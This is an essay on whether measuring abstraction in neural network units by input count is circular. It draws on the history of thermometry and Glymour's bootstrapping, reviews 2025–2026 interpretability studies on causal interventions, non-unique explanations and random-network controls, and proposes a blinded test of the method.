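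The choice of law affects the measured temperature. According to NYU's notes, thermometers that all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point give different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

One response is to declare one instrument correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this treats the choice as arbitrary and permanent, but scientists choose standards partly based on evidence and later replace them with better ones. Defining abstraction as the input count has the same drawback.

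In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton disputed this in 1808, and nobody could check the assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

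Henri Victor Regnault, whose results date from 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they must if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities differed by less than 0.3 degrees in tests up to about 340 °C. The test needed no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real property has one value in a given situation.

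Regnault's air thermometer contained mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. Chang argues that this was legitimate even though Regnault had discredited mercury thermometers. The tubes held little air, and mercury thermometers were fairly reliable at the temperatures there, so their errors could hardly affect the result, just as Fahrenheit's vessel had only a small effect on the reading.

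Chang calls the broader process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before. People first judged heat by touch. They then built thermoscopes, which show whether something is warmer or colder but give no numbers, and later thermometers. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings roughly matched their sense of touch, and then used the readings to correct that sense. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

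Some iterations only add to what people already accept. In an example from Chang, described in NYU's notes, a town names a street after its only bridge and later, when it has several bridges, names the first one Bridge Street Bridge. The name sounds circular, but it makes sense given the order of events. Other iterations correct their own starting point, as when Chang looks through a pair of glasses and sees that they are scratched. The clue procedure needs to be able to correct its starting point too, because some of the first labels will be wrong.

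Concepts can develop in the same way. Elgin argues in *Iterative Explication* that each improved version of a concept can help develop the next. Clancy's rough idea of noise might therefore be good enough to start with. Cupples (2018) finds a similar circle in the measurement of quality of life in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, and compares it to the circle that readers face when interpreting a text.

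Philosophers disagree about what success in this process shows. Chang holds that progress can't mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a measurement with the truth directly. Isaac replies that agreement between methods with different assumptions reveals something stable in the world. For example, in the early twentieth century, two methods that didn't assume a value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, gave similar estimates of it. Jean Perrin used the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid, and Robert Millikan used the electric charge on oil drops, where jittering was only a nuisance.

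The comparison with thermometers is limited because researchers who measured temperature could start with a rough ordering by touch and two reproducible events, freezing and boiling. Pairs such as "dog" and "mammal" provide a rough ordering for abstraction, but no unit provides a comparable fixed point. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that, in an important sense, showing that a quantity can be measured on a given scale comes before theorising about it. Nobody has yet shown that the abstraction of single units can be measured in this way.

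### A test that can fail

The philosopher Clark Glymour studied how evidence can support a theory when only the theory itself connects the evidence to the claim. *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) describes a strategy, which became known as bootstrapping, of using some of a theory's hypotheses to deduce instances of others from the evidence. Glymour added the condition that the deduction must not guarantee a favourable result regardless of the evidence.

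Glymour mentions the measurement of degrees of belief as an instance of the strategy. Suppose someone will pay at most u for a bet that returns u + v if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the person tries to maximise expected gain, and the degrees of belief in the statement and its opposite add up to 1, then the degree of belief in the statement is

p = u / (u + v)

Suppose someone will pay up to $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains tomorrow, and up to $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it doesn't. The formula gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which add up to 1.1. The calculation relies on the assumption that the two numbers add up to 1, but the result is still evidence against either that assumption or the one about expected gain.

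Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to help test itself, as in the betting example, but later ruled this out under criticism, according to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*. *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* concedes that David Christensen's counterexamples defeat the original formal version of Glymour's theory. Christensen (1990), in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, argues that the revised version also fails, and that any similar repair must fail. These criticisms concern whether bootstrapping can explain what makes evidence relevant to a hypothesis, and they do not justify a test that was certain to succeed.

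### Two stable readings of U

U's three detectors score 72:1, 200:1 and 392:1. If a researcher assumes that U ignores size, then on Clancy's account U should be no more abstract than its detectors. The researcher averages the counts and gets 221:1, which is within the detectors' range. If the researcher assumes instead that U groups three kinds of animal, U should be more abstract than any of its detectors. The researcher now counts all 83 pixels and gets 664:1, which is above the range. In both cases, the researcher uses the assumption to choose the calculation, and the result then appears to confirm the assumption.

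Neither check could have failed, so both violate Glymour's condition. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, and the total size of three separate patches always exceeds the size of the largest one. Both assumptions would also have passed if the detectors had read 10, 20 and 30 pixels.

Checking more units doesn't help. Suppose unit V is active only when U and a detector for wet mud are both active, and the mud detector reads 25 other pixels. If U ignores size, V depends on about 52.7 pixels on average and scores 421:1. If U groups animals, V depends on 108 pixels and scores 864:1. Either way, V scores as more abstract than U, as Clancy expects of a detector. A researcher could collect hundreds of such agreements without learning anything about U.

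Newton's method for solving equations, which NYU's notes use to illustrate iteration, can behave similarly. To solve f(x) = 0, one starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ) / f′(xₙ)

For x² − 4 = 0, a first guess of 3 leads to 2.17, then 2.01, and approaches 2. A first guess of −3 approaches −2. Both 2 and −2 satisfy the equation, and further rounds only bring each guess closer to the solution it is already approaching. If x is a length, −2 is impossible, but the equation doesn't contain that information. For U, the missing information is how the pictures came about and whether the task depends on size.

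Chang recognises the same possibility for thermometers. Two types could each have passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with each other, and Regnault could not then have used it to choose between them.

The two readings of U still disagree once we fix the task and the pictures, because it then matters whether the size of a print reflects the height of the camera or the species of the animal. Across different tasks, though, both readings could be right. Regnault assumed that temperature has a single value, but Buckner defines abstraction relative to a set of tasks, so U could be more abstract for one task than for another. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different purposes, and that none has to be the one true division.

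### What makes a loop harmless

The thermometer example and Glymour's condition suggest four conditions under which interpretation and measurement can depend on each other without circularity. The list is a reconstruction, since neither Chang nor Glymour wrote about neural networks in these works.

1. Some of the clues do not depend on the measure.
2. Some possible result would count against the interpretation.
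3. Different starting assumptions lead to the same result.
4. A check from outside the loop supports the result.

Clancy's three measurements of structure distinguish detectors from trigger units without using the input count, but they are less independent than they seem. The first two measure which inputs are active together and how strongly each one drives the unit. The third compares how often the unit and its inputs are active. In the extreme cases Clancy uses to define the roles, the first two measurements often determine the third. When they do, finding the expected frequency adds no evidence for the label. The third measurement adds evidence only when the inputs are active together and no single input is enough to activate the unit.

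The labels for framing signals and for units that ignore a difference depend on the count itself or on a judgment about what is irrelevant. Changing the label on U roughly doubles V's score, so an error in that judgment can change the result substantially, whereas the error in Regnault's thin tubes affected only a small part of the result.

Some of the labels can be tested and found wrong. If cutting the connection from the face detector to the nose detector stopped the nose detector from responding to clear noses, that would count against the label "framing signal". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability.

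Clancy proposes no such test for U, but one could add it. If the camera's height varies smoothly, prints 4 and 6 pixels wide should also be common in the training pictures. If the height is fixed and the prints come from three species, most should be close to 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. A program could search for the shape that the three detectors share without anyone knowing that it is a paw print. The result would favour one reading over the other, but not conclusively, because a camera with three fixed heights would also produce three clusters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kuhn similarly held that measurements test a theory only in comparison with an alternative.

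A researcher could check the effect of the starting assumptions by running the whole procedure twice, once with each label for U. Fahrenheit's vessel passes this kind of check and U fails it, but the two runs still show which comparisons depend on U's label. V ranks above U in both runs, so that ranking holds with either label. A detector that reads 50 pixels scores 400:1, which is above U in one run and below it in the other, so that comparison is unreliable. With 20 ambiguous units there would be 1,048,576 combinations of labels, and the researcher would have to test a sample of them.

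Agreement between runs also can't support an assumption all the runs share. Isaac points out that every method of measuring Avogadro's number assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement was good evidence for the number but not, in the same way, for the existence of particles. Every run of Clancy's procedure assumes that the input count tracks abstraction, so even perfect agreement between runs would not test that assumption.

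An outside check can't rely on the assumption it tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Allan Franklin and colleagues, who consider using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer itself relies on the expansion of mercury, but scientists can first calibrate it against a thermometer that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion.

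Clancy's cross-checks don't go this far, since the clues all come from the same network and training set. Williams and colleagues recommend studying how a model behaves in unusual cases, including where it breaks down, for evidence about what happens inside it. One could enlarge a picture of a small print and see whether the network's answer changes from "domestic cat" to "leopard". If it does, size is not noise for the network as a whole. That would favour the grouping reading but not prove it, because the network may get the size from units other than U.

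A check that produces a number is harder to explain away than one that produces a label. Isaac notes that scientists can always save a classification by redrawing its boundaries, as they could when deciding whether guinea pigs are rodents. Similarly, someone who thought U grouped three kinds of cat, then found that dog prints also activate it, could say that it groups animals with paws. But if two thermometers differ by six degrees, describing them differently doesn't remove the difference. Even when two numerical methods agree, the agreement may come from a bias they share.

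The procedure therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions when it distinguishes detectors from trigger units. Circularity is still a problem when the procedure distinguishes ignoring a difference from grouping by it, and that distinction would have to rest mostly on outside evidence.

### Lopes's regress concerns what content is

Lopes makes a separate charge of circularity, using Husserl's argument about red triangles and red squares. Lopes argues that networks that abstract from similarities can't produce real concepts. On this view, a concept must have exactly the same content each time it occurs, or it couldn't be used in logical reasoning. A convolutional network groups similar patterns of pixels, then similar groups of patterns, and so on. However many layers it has, the result is still a set of similarities, so the network can represent something cat-like but never simply a cat.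 Explaining "cat" by "cat-like" would be circular, because saying what makes things cat-like already requires the concept of a cat.

Lopes finds support in the 2012 paper on the image classifier AlexNet. The paper treated two pictures as similar for the network if they produced similar patterns across the 4,096 activations in one of its last layers. Unlike identity of content, this similarity is a matter of degree.

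This argument is about what gives a representation its content. Williams and colleagues separate that question from which contents a given model represents, and measuring abstraction depends on the second question. If Lopes is right, U represents only something paw-print-like, but it still depends on 83 pixels in total, and a researcher still has to find out whether size matters to being paw-print-like. If Lopes is wrong and U represents an exact concept, the researcher still doesn't know which one. The regress doesn't cause the measurement problem, and it makes the problem harder only in that blurred contents would make it less clear which inputs are relevant.

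An empiricist can accept the regress and reject the demand for exact content. In Lopes's account of this option, the success of image networks shows that excellent recognition needs only approximate content, and researchers can try to approximate logical reasoning too. Lopes doesn't think this is enough, because a network might recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter by their resemblance to one another without representing Jeter as an individual. Lopes would therefore add a second system that works with exact symbols, a "language of thought".

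An empiricist could also deny that the regress starts. A network can group two pictures without a prior concept of how they are alike. Its weights make it respond to some differences and not to others, and training adjusts the weights according to the errors they cause. The weights and training therefore determine in what respect the pictures count as alike. This reply explains how grouping can begin, but it leaves open whether the resulting content could ever be exact enough for logic.

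## How interpretation and measurement can agree and both be wrong

Unit U is a made-up unit with two rival interpretations, each of which passes the checks based on it. Researchers have found the same problem in real networks. In several experiments from 2025, interpretations scored highly even though the network had learned nothing, or even though incompatible interpretations scored just as well.

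### Swapping internal states

One way to interpret a network is to guess which algorithm it uses, then test the guess by swapping internal states between inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly a good result on this test supports the guess.

In one task, a small network receives four objects, each described by four numbers. It has to answer yes if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. For the objects A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.

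In a second input, D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy only that result into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer changes to yes. If the network uses this algorithm, the same swap inside the network should also change its answer to yes. The researcher runs the network on the second input, records the part of its state that should hold the first comparison, copies it into the run on the first input, and lets the network finish. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

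Researchers also have to find the part of the state to copy. Each layer of this network has 16 neurons, and a comparison may be spread over all of them. Researchers therefore train a reversible function, the alignment map, which turns the 16 activations into 16 new numbers. They reserve some of the new numbers for each comparison, swap only those, and convert the result back into activations. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the map so that the network's answer after a swap agrees with the algorithm's as often as possible.

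Sutter and colleagues compared maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest used the neurons as they were, the next could rotate the activation space, and the most flexible was a neural network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the comparisons were easy to find. With the most flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so that pattern disappeared. This map also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

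The results were more extreme for language models. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the hypothesised algorithm computed the answer from the order of the names. Of the Pythia models tested, only the two larger ones ever learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, accuracy was practically 100% at every size before any training.

This can happen because the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a layer's state still differs for every input, even if it is scrambled. A flexible map can recover the input from the state, compare the first two objects, and store the result in the reserved numbers. After the swap, it can convert the numbers back into any state that makes the network give the required answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and have at least one internal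 state that leads to each answer.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions. Two are the conditions just described. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network already solves the task. A random network doesn't meet the last assumption, so the high scores that experiments found in random networks don't follow from the theorem.

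The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. For a third algorithm, which stored the first object for later, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map could memorise a training set of 1,000 examples, scoring over 99% on it, but it lacked the capacity to fit 1.28 million examples and failed even on that training data.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the worst of this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only after full training. But the test will miss a correct algorithm if the network stores its information in a form that rotations can't find. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

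*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without any indication of where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating the variables also requires assigning each one its own separate block of the network.

### A match that explains little

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it matters less than it seems. They allow that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map, however complicated, matches the two, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

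One example is a circuit for the same matching task that compares the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects without comparing the second pair separately. One can still infer whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the first comparison and the final answer are both yes or both no. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore counts as implementing the algorithm with two separate comparisons, although many people would feel that it doesn't.

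Geiger and colleagues trace that feeling to what people want from explanations. If a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child compares each pair, we expect the child to manage arrows too, and we would give up the explanation if the child failed. A map that fits only the inputs used to train it gives us no reason to expect success on new ones. They mention work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with rotations alone helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

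If every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm, a perfect score on the swapping test can't show that one algorithm is right and another wrong. Geiger and colleagues concede that a representation's causal role isn't enough to explain behaviour nobody has observed yet, and that researchers then need to know how the system learns. Both points strengthen the demand for evidence from outside the match.

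They overstate one point in their favour by writing that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks. This is true only of the algorithm that stored the first object. Such maps came close to perfect accuracy for the other two algorithms in the matching task and for the task with names.

Still, the experiment with names supports the reply's main claim. The map's accuracy was low when it was tested on names that were not in its training data. Its high scores had come from new sentences that reused the training names.

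### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a rigid map wouldn't solve the problem if several explanations fitted the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check very large numbers of explanations.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first, and return true if either check succeeds.

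Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that fitted their activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete sets of labels on average, or more than 45,000 in total. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and used swaps to find neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

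Part of this freedom comes from choosing which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is on when at least one input is on, so it is a trigger unit in Clancy's terms, but raising the threshold to 1.5 makes it a detector, which is on only when both inputs are. We would have to use Clancy's clues to settle which type it is before we could interpret the input count, and the clue about which inputs are active together needs its own threshold.

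As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease stopped at about four.

XOR is an unusually weak test of an explanation because it has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. A network trained on millions of varied pictures gives a researcher many more chances to rule explanations out. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its narrow final layers alone. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since an entirely different explanation may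 need only one more neuron.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. But that isn't enough for measuring abstraction, because two explanations that predict the same answers may give the same unit different roles, and so different scores.

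### Accurate descriptions of untrained networks

Descriptions of single units have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 learned units from each autoencoder. A language model described each unit from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the unit.

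In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where the trained model received new random numbers for every occurrence of a word, so it couldn't recognise repeated words.

The descriptions could still have been accurate. A network with random weights receives the same numbers each time the same word appears, so some of its units respond reliably to that word. In the random models, Heap and colleagues found units that responded to single words such as "papers", "small" and "tasks", which are easy to describe accurately. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a high score that the network had learned something.

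They also tried a measure closely related to abstraction. For each unit, they calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each word or word piece in its strongest examples, then computed the entropy of those shares. A unit that responds only to "tasks" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words scores 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later units were less tied to particular words. In random models, it tended to be lower and showed no such rise.

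This entropy can be computed without interpreting the units, but it isn't a reliable measure of abstraction by itself. It was consistently high in the control with random numbers, where the descriptions explained almost nothing. A unit that responded only to the word "jealousy" would score zero, even though jealousy is an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues call the entropy only an indirect sign of abstractness. It worked better in combination with the descriptions, because only the trained models had units that responded to many different words and were still easy to describe.

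### What the safeguards can detect

A random-network control detects scores that don't depend on training. The flexible maps fail this control, and so do many average description scores. The input count needs the same control because it also grows with depth in untrained networks. But passing the control only shows that training made a difference. Both readings of U could score far better in a trained network than in a random one, even though at most one of them can be right about a given task.

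How well a test on new data detects memorisation depends on how much those data differ from the training data. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples kept out of the map's training, and random networks still scored highly. The problem appeared only when they tested the map on new names. For U, more pictures with prints 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide would be a weaker test than pictures with prints 4 and 6 pixels wide. A failure is also ambiguous, because a map trained on more names might have worked on the new ones.

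A third safeguard is to test an interpretation on interventions that weren't used to form it. In the matching task, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the two-comparison algorithm on swaps of the first comparison, of the second, and of both together. One could instead train only on the single swaps and test on the double swaps. This would catch a map that fitted the single swaps without keeping the two comparisons separate. But it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for the test interventions.

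All these tests look for signs that an interpretation is wrong. When a network's contents are known, researchers can compare the interpretation with the right answer. The compiler Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a network built like a language model. InterpBench is a collection of networks trained to follow known algorithms, so their weights are more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are. Both can reveal when a method gives wrong answers with high confidence, but success on them doesn't guarantee success on networks whose algorithms nobody specified.

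Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used such networks to test a way of telling whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether each network's internal activity resembles that of its own variant more closely than that of the other network. If s is the number of times it does in n rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score is

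1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

For the test, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two use counting. They built each program into a network and generated 100 variants of it with a technique from the InterpBench project. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers would hardly have distinguished them, but the scores did. Scores were high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

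This is good evidence that the method can detect different algorithms behind the same answers. But it wouldn't show whether anyone had described those algorithms correctly, and two networks given the same interpretation could both be mislabeled. It also wouldn't help with U, whose two versions respond identically to the same pictures. For ordinary language models, Sun and Toneva had to rely on earlier studies to know which parts they could change safely, so any mistakes in those studies would carry over.

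### A proposed test of the input count

The test proposed below would apply Clancy's count and clues to a network whose units have known roles, without telling the people doing the measuring what those roles are. The test's numbers are only illustrative.

One team, the designers, invents 40 footprint shapes, each in three sizes. For 20 shapes chosen at random, the size varies because the camera moves up and down, and the network has to name the same animal at every size. For the other 20, the camera stays still, the three sizes belong to three related species, and the network has to name both the species and the family.

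The designers train the network on these pictures, forcing each of 40 chosen units to activate whenever one particular shape appears, at any size, and leaving the other weights free. They then know that 20 of the units ignore size and 20 group species, and they seal this list. They also add a few brightness units, which should rank lowest for abstraction.

They also build a second network by hand, with the same kind of wiring leading up to all 40 units. A procedure that uses only this wiring can only guess which units group species. If it gets many more than 20 of the 40 right, information about the sealed list must have leaked.

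Before testing the clues, the designers test the count itself by giving it the correct labels. They average the count for units that ignore size and use the total for units that group species. They then compare the resulting order with the one they built in, which ranks a unit for a family above a unit for any single species. The count could get this order wrong even with perfect labels. Suppose one family in the hand-built network leaves prints 3, 4 and 5 pixels wide. Its unit depends on 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 pixels and scores 400:1. A detector for a single species with prints 9 pixels wide depends on 81 pixels and scores 648:1, so the count would rank it above the family's unit. Across all pairs, the count should at least do better than the simpler rankings by uncorrected count and by layer number.

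A second team settles on its attribution method and thresholds using a practice network, so that it can't adjust them later to get a pleasing result. It then receives the trained network without the list. It runs the clue procedure once starting from the guess that all 40 units ignore size, once from the guess that they all group species, and 20 more times from random guesses. Each run continues until the labels stop changing.

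In the first round, the team may use only Clancy's clues from inside the network. In the second, it may also look at the training labels and the distribution of print sizes. The team may not enlarge a print in either round to see whether the network names a different species. The designers save that intervention for a final check on the submitted labels.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
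| With correct labels, the count ranks units no better than the uncorrected count or layer number | The count fails as a measure of abstraction, however good the clues are |
| Runs end close to the guesses they started from | The clues don't correct wrong labels, so the procedure is circular in practice |
| Runs agree with each other but match only about 20 of the 40 sealed labels | The runs share an error, and their agreement is no evidence |
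| Runs agree and match at least 30 labels in the first round | Clancy's clues work for this network |
| Runs reach 30 only in the second round | The procedure works, but only with evidence from outside the network |

A team that guessed by tossing a coin for each unit would get 30 or more right about once in 900 attempts. But units in the same network may share errors, so the designers should repeat the test on perhaps ten networks trained from different starting weights. They should also include an untrained copy. If the procedure labels the untrained copy's units just as consistently, the labels don't reflect anything the network learned.

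The outcome of the first round is hard to predict. The two readings of U suggest that Clancy's clues will fail to distinguish ignoring size from grouping species. But a trained network has to pass information about size on to its species answers for one set of shapes and can discard it for the other. This difference may leave a trace in the later layers, which a researcher could find by checking what else the detectors feed into. If the clues did distinguish the two, the designers could add framing signals and polysemantic units before anyone relied on the procedure in a language model.
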